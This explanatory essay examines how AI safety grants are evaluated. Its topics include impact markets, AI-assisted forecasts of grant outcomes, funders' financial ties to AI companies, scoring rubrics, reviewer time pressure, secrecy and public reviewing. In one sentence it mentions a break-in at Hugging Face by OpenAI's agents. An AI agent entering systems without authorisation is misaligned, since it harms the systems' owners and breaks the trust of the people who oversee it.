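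Trials that touched on AI had similar trouble. Manifund offered certificates for entries to an Open Philanthropy essay contest about AI, but received few submissions and none of the winners. In 2024 it ran a market for projects on any subject, including AI alignment, that had applied for a direct grant from the blog Astral Codex Ten and not received one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund agreed to consider paying for successful projects a year later. Manifund (2024) reported that investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects, compared with the $1.35 million that the blog's own round gave to 33. Some of the $50,000 came from people to whom Manifund had given $500 each because there were so few investors. In a third programme, the best projects had received no money in advance, so an ordinary prize would have worked as well. Manifund had found no case in which certificates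 led to better funding decisions.

These trials were too small to show that the idea can't work, since few people will study a project carefully for a share of a few hundred dollars. Manifund's *What happened to impact markets?* concedes that small tests were not worth the complication, but calls such markets the best way known to coordinate philanthropy at scale. It suggests that some charities could become companies instead, so early backers could own ordinary shares. One reader objected that most of the rewarded work would have happened anyway, and that people won't work for a payment they can't count on. Simple retroactive grants exist in AI governance, but they are tiny. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists one of about $1,000, made in November 2025 to someone who had presented a poster at a workshop.

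Manifund has also estimated the return on early funding for Timaeus, a research group that studies how AI models develop during training. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 through Manifund. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) credits Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million, and calculates a 53-fold return on the 2023 funding. The return would be 13-fold if Timaeus were credited with 5%, and 133-fold if it were credited with 50%, roughly its share of Resolution's founding team.

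This calculation measures how much another funder decided to spend, whatever the percentage. An investor can sell shares that have risen in value, but $160 million given to a charity is a cost until the charity does something useful with it. The calculation is good evidence that Manifund's grantmakers spotted a group Coefficient would later like, but it tells a donor who doubts Coefficient's judgement much less.

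### Forecasts and reviews by AI

AI systems could make predictions about far more grants than people have time for. Manifund built an early tool, Manival, that searches the web for information on a donor's criteria, such as the team's expertise or theory of change, and scores the project on each. A language model then combines the scores into an overall assessment. Manival can also imitate a particular grantmaker. Manifund's *Announcing Manival* recommends using it to flag projects that deserve a closer look, not to make decisions. Its scores can be wrong, as one user found after checking why an applicant they knew had scored surprisingly low. Manival had marked the project down for giving no information about its team, when the project had given plenty.

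Manifund has since also used AI to assess past grants. For its fundraising appeal *Regranting in 2026* (2026), staff asked Anthropic's Claude to rank all the grants its regrantors had made, and included six of Claude's top eight in a list of successes. This is a quick way to find successful grants, but donors would learn more if Manifund searched for failures in the same way.

The most detailed public attempt to date is by FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecaster. It took 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money at the end of July 2026 and estimated the chance that each would achieve a particular outcome by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, part of the sum requested or all of it. The outcomes required someone outside the organisation to act on its new work in public. FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* gives the results for all 18. The last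 column here divides the gain by the size of the request:

| Organisation | Outcome | Full request | Chance with no gift | Chance with full gift | Points gained per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 |
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians in G7 countries outside the US back its campaign | $1,000,000 | 39% | 70% | 3.1 |
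| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | 1.8 |
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 0.5 |
| Forethought | Two official policy documents rely on its new research | $2,900,000 | 12% | 21% | 0.3 |

This is the right question to forecast, because it compares the world with the gift to the world without it and allows for other donors stepping in. The forecasts for intermediate sums are useful too. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligent AI, is forecast to gain 15 points from the first $250,000 and only 16 more from the next $750,000. The forecaster can also detect outdated proposals. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* attributes the low figure for Timaeus to its merger into the well-funded Resolution. It also notes that Apart Research was still running a year after the date its appeal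 gave for the end of its funding.

The figures are a poor guide to which group deserves the money, as FutureSearch warns, because the outcomes differ so much in importance. AI Safety Camp comes first in the table, and the donor with $50,000 could meet its whole request. But the camp's outside assessors treated new researchers as its main product, and the forecast does not count them. PauseAI US might consider ten signatures in Congress worth more than any number of adopted research outputs. FutureSearch also did not contact the applicants. It warns that its forecaster spends little effort on red flags that barely affect the chance of the outcome, so a group with a serious conflict of interest could still get a good forecast.

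The gain from a gift is also hard to check. If a donor gives PauseAI US the full $450,000, people can later score the 15% forecast, but they can't see what would have happened without the gift. Scoring many such forecasts could show whether FutureSearch's probabilities are well calibrated for groups that got the money and for groups that didn't. It could not show that the money made the difference, because donors tend to choose groups that are likely to succeed anyway. To test that, a funder would have to choose at random among many proposals it considers equally good.

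## Do conflicts of interest, secrecy and lack of time distort recommendations?

Even a funder that chose at random among equally good proposals would need someone to judge which proposals were equally good. In AI safety, that person has often worked with some of the applicants, may depend on money made from AI companies, and rarely has enough time. Outsiders usually can't read the evaluator's reasoning. These conditions are more dangerous if they lead most evaluators to make the same mistake than if they cause random errors, because random errors partly cancel out when a donor consults several evaluators.

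### Do funders favour people like themselves?

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for mandatory safety standards and later shut down. In a series of posts in 2025, he argued that AI safety funders pay for too much research and too little advocacy. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and that the funders' own teams had four people with a research background for every political advocate. He also looked up the staff of five funders and, as far as he could tell, nobody who worked on their AI grants had ever been a grantmaker outside the effective altruism movement. Longview employed someone who had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for a decade, but not on its AI team.

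Green-Lowe suggests that people who have written papers see the merits of a paper more easily than those of a lobbying campaign, and that they may be friends with the researchers who apply. If they judge applications informally, they may never notice that they favor research.

He was hardly neutral, because all five funders had turned the Center down. But he published what they told him:

| Funder | Explanation given to the Center for AI Policy |
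|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | Good policy ideas, but doubts about its political skill and lobbying record |
| Longview | More promising policy groups than its donors could fund |
| Long-Term Future Fund | A standard letter saying it had too many applications to give feedback |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Anonymous comments from recommenders, with no figures |
| Macroscopic | No reasons, only that it had consulted its advisers |

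These replies show that applicants learn little about why they failed, but they are weak evidence of a bias towards research. A funder that preferred research would have little reason to complain that a lobbying group wasn't good enough at lobbying. Open Philanthropy also explained that money for 501(c)(4) groups is scarce, partly because their donors get worse tax treatment. Hazell (2026), who had just left Coefficient's AI governance team, says in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that funders sometimes have firm preferences against work their staff would like to support. A team of former lobbyists might also have funded mostly researchers under these limits.

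Green-Lowe's best argument for advocacy is that the field already has a dozen good policy ideas that nobody is turning into bills. One reader agreed that the most valuable work was increasingly political, while the movement and its funders leaned towards neutrality. That is a reasonable case for more advocates, but it doesn't show that this group deserved the money.

Mowshowitz and Dickens both thought highly of the Center in 2024, so the five funders' verdict was not the only informed opinion. The funders may also not have reached it independently. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders told the Center that they had mainly deferred to people in Washington. If the other funders asked the same people, the opinions of a few people may have decided all five applications.

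Personal ties are easy to find in a field this small. One manager of the Long-Term Future Fund had worked at the Center until February 2024, a month before the fund rejected the Center's application. It is unclear whether that manager took part in the decision. There is good reason to consult people who have worked for an applicant, since they know more about it than outsiders do, but their ties to it are a good reason to leave the decision to others.

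The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round is a rare case in which outsiders can check for self-dealing. The fund named Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who both help to lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as recommenders on its main panel. But nearly all the money recommended for MIRI came from the freedom panel, on which neither of them sat. They evidently did not use their places to fund their own organisation, though people who respected them may have been inclined to favour it. Three of the twelve recommenders stayed anonymous, so outsiders can't check them in the same way.

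Favouritism towards a whole movement is harder to detect. In *Zvi's thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, Mowshowitz observed that most of the money in an earlier round had gone to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism. This could be favouritism, or such organisations may have done most of the relevant work at the time. To tell which, someone would have to compare them with similar applicants from outside the movement.

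### What a scoring rubric would change

Green-Lowe wants funders to adopt rubrics, which set out in advance what earns points and how many. He spent five years at an organisation that ran grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. There, a rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the qualities that nobody could count, and the organisers published the totals. In AI safety, he would let funders overrule the score if they wrote down why.

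He sent the five funders a draft. Several people corrected details, but he thought the corrections didn't affect his main point. One manager of the Long-Term Future Fund replied that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria, and that this fund deliberately used people with different principles. Another grantmaker worried that if meetings with Congress earned points, groups would arrange hundreds of worthless ones.

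Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities that help animals, publishes its criteria and a review of each charity it recommends, so the claim that no good fund has formal criteria is too strong. Charities can therefore see what the evaluator thought of them, and donors can object to particular judgements. Green-Lowe's description of AI safety funders also needs qualifying. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for its AI governance grants, including track record and strategic judgement. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average exceeded a threshold, which was 2.9 at one point. Neither funder stated how much each consideration counted or what an applicant had to do to score well on it.

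If funders published their rubrics, evaluators would find it harder to penalise one applicant for a weakness they overlooked in another. Open Philanthropy's letter to the Center, for example, did not mention three of the funder's six considerations. Applicants could also decide not to apply, or not to hire staff for work that nobody would fund. The cost would be modest. Green-Lowe calculates that a funder giving $100 million a year could pay a couple of full-time staff to write and explain rubrics for about $600,000.

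A rubric would not remove a bias towards research, because somebody has to choose the weights. Suppose the think tank scores 9 out of 10 for the quality of its ideas and 4 for political skill, while the campaign scores 4 and 9. The think tank wins by 7 points to 6 if ideas count for 60% of the total, and the campaign wins by the same margin if political skill does. Former researchers might choose the first set of weights and believe they had been objective. But the rubric would at least make their choice visible, and a donor could rerun the scores with different weights.

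Green-Lowe partly identifies another problem with his comparison with homelessness. He says AI governance funders get almost no feedback on which grants worked. Without it, they can't learn whether a meeting with a senator's aide deserves one point or ten. To deal with worthless meetings, he proposes adding a score for meeting quality, but that score takes the same kind of judgement that the rubric was meant to constrain. Published criteria don't guarantee good choices even where more feedback exists, as Giving What We Can's 2023 decision not to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators shows.

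Another of the fund's managers once suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right. Green-Lowe replied that if funders can't estimate the order of magnitude of a grant's effect, they should fund every plausible group in the most effective category, which he believes is advocacy. But funders who can't estimate the value of individual grants would also struggle to tell which category is most effective.

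Funders could easily test rubrics by having two evaluators separately score the same 30 applications, half with a rubric and half without, to see whether the rubric makes them agree more. They could also ask a few people with long experience of Congress to rate the advocacy groups without seeing the regular staff's ratings. If the outsiders consistently rated those groups higher than the staff did, that would be better evidence of bias than a count of researchers and advocates. Since Green-Lowe wrote, Manifund has reported that Coefficient is recruiting AI policy staff in Washington, which could address part of his complaint.

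### Does money from AI companies buy leniency?

Other critics worry about ties to the companies that governance groups are supposed to restrain. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the industry and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should take over from them. A donor can judge the philosophical objection, about AI inheriting the future, by reading what evaluators believe. Whether they are too close to the industry is a factual question, and much of the evidence is public.

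Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from four of its largest competitors combined. Transformer also has a tie of its own, disclosing in the same article that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

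Such ties could affect a recommendation in at least two ways. First, an evaluator may hope for future income from a donor. Under Lightcone Commons' 2% fee, for example, an evaluator earns $100,000 when an Anthropic employee gives away $5 million on the evaluator's advice. An evaluator who recommended a group that campaigns to shut Anthropic down might lose that client. Second, a foundation that holds shares in an AI company loses money if a regulator's decision or the result of a safety test damages that company.

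The second possibility attracted a lot of attention in September 2026, when the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR, which tests Anthropic's models, has a conflict of interest because some of its support can be traced to Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the allegation without checking it, and cites *Forbes* estimates that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had moved a stake of up to 0.8% of Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle. At the company's May 2026 valuation, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion.

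Moskovitz replied that the shares were entirely in the foundation, with "no personal benefit". Berger said the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. METR says it refuses funding from AI companies, although the companies give it substantial free use of their models for testing. These replies answer well any suggestion that Moskovitz gets richer from lenient tests, but the foundation still has its own interest. If a damning report cut Anthropic's value by 5%, a stake of that size would lose about $390 million, over five times the $71 million in new commitments METR announced in the previous six months.

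This shows only how large the interest could be. Neither Bass's allegation nor the replies, as Protos reports them, includes an example of METR softening a test result or Coefficient refusing a grant to protect Anthropic. Comparing METR's findings on Anthropic's models with findings from testers who have no such funding would give better evidence. Donors could also check whether groups that want to restrict Anthropic get less money than equally able groups that don't. Funders could make this easier by listing their AI shares. Good Ventures' latest tax filing names hundreds of public companies but groups private investments into general categories.

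Leaders of the movement have replied to the wider criticism in general terms. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism says the movement's ideas are strange enough that people sometimes misunderstand them, and that it could explain them better. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thinks it is good that the movement has no single leader. Neither reply deals with who owns what. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticises the movement from the opposite direction. He accuses groups tied to it of pushing for tougher regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry has tamed it. Both criticisms could be partly right if the groups favour rules that Anthropic can accept and avoid those that would stop it.

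The Astralis Foundation's rule against gifts from major AI companies and their employees is the clearest available protection against conflicts of interest. If every funder adopted it, the field would lose most of the new money it expects. A less costly rule would accept the money but keep those donors out of decisions about groups that test or try to regulate their employers.

### What happens if AI shares crash?

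AI wealth also makes funders' budgets less stable. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. He gives the example of Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents while relying on a $36 million grant from Coefficient.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), who founded Manifund, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both have a lot of wealth tied to AI. Chen asked people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One cited Claude's estimate of 10% and thought the true figure was, if anything, higher. If half of a funder's assets followed AI shares, an 80% fall in those shares would reduce its total assets by 40%.

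This might not matter if shares crash because the technology disappoints, since money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI had stalled, as one of Chen's commenters suggested. But shares could also crash because a government seized control of the leading company or favoured a rival, and Chen mentions a similar possibility. Dangerous AI might then arrive on schedule while the groups that test it were dismissing staff. An evaluator could allow for this by asking how long a group could operate if its largest funder halved its grants, and by giving some weight to reserves that would otherwise look excessive.

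### Too much money for too few policy groups

Even donors with no conflict of interest may find few policy groups to choose from. Leicht warned in *The Flood*, an essay written before Anthropic listed its shares, that new AI wealth would reach only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington, most of which had made the same tactical bet. Those groups expect the public to care more about AI each year, so they reject compromises now in the hope of a better law later. They also belong to a broad alliance, including child safety groups and labour unions, that formed to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws.

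Leicht's example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill of nearly 300 pages by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into a federal law and given more money to the government's testing body. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development, as the industry had long wanted. Prominent safety groups rejected it. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that, Leicht says, did not mention the bill's safety provisions. He doubts that the bill would have passed even without this opposition, but he worries that other politicians will now be afraid to propose their own compromises.

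Evaluators' usual methods would make the problem worse. They look for a track record, good connections and the capacity to spend more, and only the established groups have all three. Each gift then makes those groups look even safer. The recommender who deferred to people in Washington may have picked up their tactics as well as their opinion of the Center.

Leicht admits to liking the draft, and a donor who thinks it gave away too much can reasonably see the groups' discipline as a strength. His remedy, a wider range of organisations, also works less well in politics than in investing, where backing one company doesn't usually make another fail. If one group tells Congress that safety advocates will accept a deal and another says they never will, they weaken each other, and legislators may choose whichever asks for less. Diversity is most useful where groups don't have to agree, for example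 in reaching different parties or preparing several draft laws before anyone needs them. An evaluator could help by saying which tactical bet each recommended group has made, so that donors can tell whether the groups they support are all making the same one.

### Thirty hours for 200 applications

The best evidence on lack of time comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks each recommender for about 30 hours of work. In 2026 recommenders faced about 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by one of them, describes a task in which recommenders had an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and rate their interest in each from 0 to 4, or about 18 to 24 seconds per application. They also had to evaluate at least 50 applications, which would have allowed about 36 minutes each if they had spent all 30 hours on it. The writer thinks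 they personally did not read any application in full, and says recommenders often relied on AI-written summaries.

Haste can directly affect grants, because the fund's software calculates them from recommenders' curves. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The recommender raised the limit for some applicants after the writer objected. A recommender who suspected the example was about them thought the curves made more sense in context, but endorsed the whole post. The writer also expects that several recommenders left the settings for matching pledges at their defaults, which may not have reflected their views.

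The head of the organisation that runs the fund corrected several details. For instance, recommenders had divided up the applications for closer study, and one software fault had affected only three proposals and lasted less than a day. The people who approve the fund's speculation grants had also awarded more than $8 million in April and May, so some applicants did not have to wait for the round. The fund's staff were reluctant to shorten the application form because they expected a shorter one to attract more careless applications, which would take attention from serious ones. These points are fair, but they don't change the basic arithmetic.

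Mowshowitz, who was serving for the fourth time, considered the specific criticisms valid but remained positive about the fund overall. Mowshowitz had spent more than 30 hours on every round, sometimes several times more, and still felt very short of time, despite having evaluated many of the applicants before. A group that no recommender has heard of may get only 20 seconds of attention. Lack of time therefore probably favours familiar names, which can look like favouritism even when nobody intends it.

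The writer guessed that the fund's grants achieve more than half of what a better system could have achieved with the same budget. For a main round of about $63 million, the loss would be up to roughly $30 million. The guess is rough, and the writer made it before seeing which grants the funder would make.

Full-time grantmakers are short of time too. Hazell estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated AI safety grants full time. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million. At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that might have been good enough fail or wait too long because nobody could examine them properly. Coefficient also paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to give staff more time to look for projects themselves. That may well produce better grants on average, but it closes a route for people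 the staff don't know. Hazell was trying to recruit grantmakers and so had a reason to emphasize the shortage, but the fund's recommenders describe much the same problem.

Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, proposes that specialists publish finished project plans, so that grantmakers only have to decide who can carry them out. At present, an applicant must identify a need, design a project and show that they are the right person to run it, and one grantmaker judges all three. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, already pays $10,000 for each project proposal it publishes. The approach should suit a dataset or a testing tool, but it suits lobbying less well, because a plan to persuade a particular committee may be worthless without the one person its members trust. Grantmakers also told Kim that the major funders have no explicit written strategy to judge proposals against,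 which supports part of Green-Lowe's complaint.

### Why so much stays secret

Policy groups often have good reasons for secrecy. An official may stop asking for frank advice if the adviser tells donors about it. A campaign that publishes its plan for winning over a committee also reveals it to opponents. Funders have reasons too, since a public rejection could hurt an applicant's chances elsewhere, and Hazell points out that recipients can take a badly worded email from a grantmaker more seriously than its writer intended.

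Practice has become less open over time, at least at the Long-Term Future Fund. Its *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) gave reasons for individual grants. For example, the fund again supported Ought, a group trying to apply alignment ideas to real products, partly because Ought got almost all its money from two sources. Publishing these reasons let readers disagree, as many did, and Sempere could follow up the early grants only because the fund had said what they were for. The fund's report on January 2022 to April 2023 gives less detail on some grants because 52 grantees, accounting for 16% of the 327 grants and 12% of the money, asked it not to publish reports on theirs.

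Secrecy can also cover criticism of the funders. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 recommenders wanted to write about the part of the process that worried them most, but the fund suggested waiting until it had settled its policy in September. It had been trying out rules to limit the share of its money that went to advocacy. The request was reasonable, but applicants had to prepare for the round without knowing the rules.

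When evidence is kept secret, donors can't tell whether it is strong or weak. Hazell says that many of the most impressive successes at Coefficient are too sensitive to describe, and suggests that people considering a career in grantmaking ask grantmakers for examples. Suppose an evaluator would claim to know of private successes for 90% of good groups and 60% of mediocre ones, since mediocre groups tell encouraging stories too. A donor who thought a group was equally likely to be good or mediocre should then put the chance that it is good at only 60% after hearing the claim. If the evaluator made such claims for just 10% of mediocre groups, the donor could put that chance at 90%. The donor therefore needs to know how often the evaluator makes such claims about groups that later disappoint, but secrecy hides that too.

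Evaluators could reduce the loss without exposing anyone by publishing private successes after an election or once an official has left office. They could also let an independent person read the evidence in confidence and report how convincing it was, as Longview did for several grants when Giving What We Can audited its fund.

### Reviewing in public

A new platform, grantmaking.ai, is meant to make more of this discussion public. Brooks (2026) explains in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that experienced grantmakers share their real views only in private conversations, which new donors never hear. The site has a profile for each organisation or project, with its funding needs and comments from reviewers. The founders also hope that unknown people will build a reputation by writing good reviews and eventually be given money to grant.

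To test the idea, the platform opened a $1 million round in June 2026 for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Brooks (2026), in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, named three reviewers: Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS; Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb Research; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and donor. Because they are named, readers can look for conflicts of interest, such as Kidd reviewing an applicant who trained at MATS. The platform set aside $100,000 of the money for the best commenters to give away and required grantees to post public updates quarterly. Applications were mostly public, but applicants could keep sensitive details private.

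Public reviewing creates a new risk. A reader pointed out during the round that reviewers might follow the first few comments or a well-known name, and suggested collecting their opinions privately before showing them the discussion. Brooks replied that the team had considered not letting reviewers see one another's scores but decided against it for this round.

Copying would make the reviews look much more reliable than they are. Suppose three reviewers each have a 70% chance of being right about whether a project is good, and a donor starts with even odds. If all three approve it independently, the chance that it is good rises to 93%. If two of them copied the third, the chance is only 70%, but the donor sees the same three approvals. Hiding the scores until every reviewer had submitted one would take almost no effort.

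Brooks also recognises that low-quality reviews could help harmful projects, that public criticism could hurt people, and that applicants might compete for popularity. Reviewers who may later apply for money have a reason to praise others in public and keep their doubts private. The platform gives funders access to private comments on request, which should make criticism easier, but ordinary readers see only the more flattering public comments.

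The team aimed to make its decisions by July 28, but does not appear to have published an assessment of the results. Since one purpose was to test whether public information leads to faster and better grants, the most useful report would compare the reviewers' first opinions with what the grantees had done a year later. The reviews may already influence larger sums, because Lightcone Commons also takes applications from grantmaking.ai. A donor who finds the same project praised on both platforms should check whether the second evaluator had read the first one's review.
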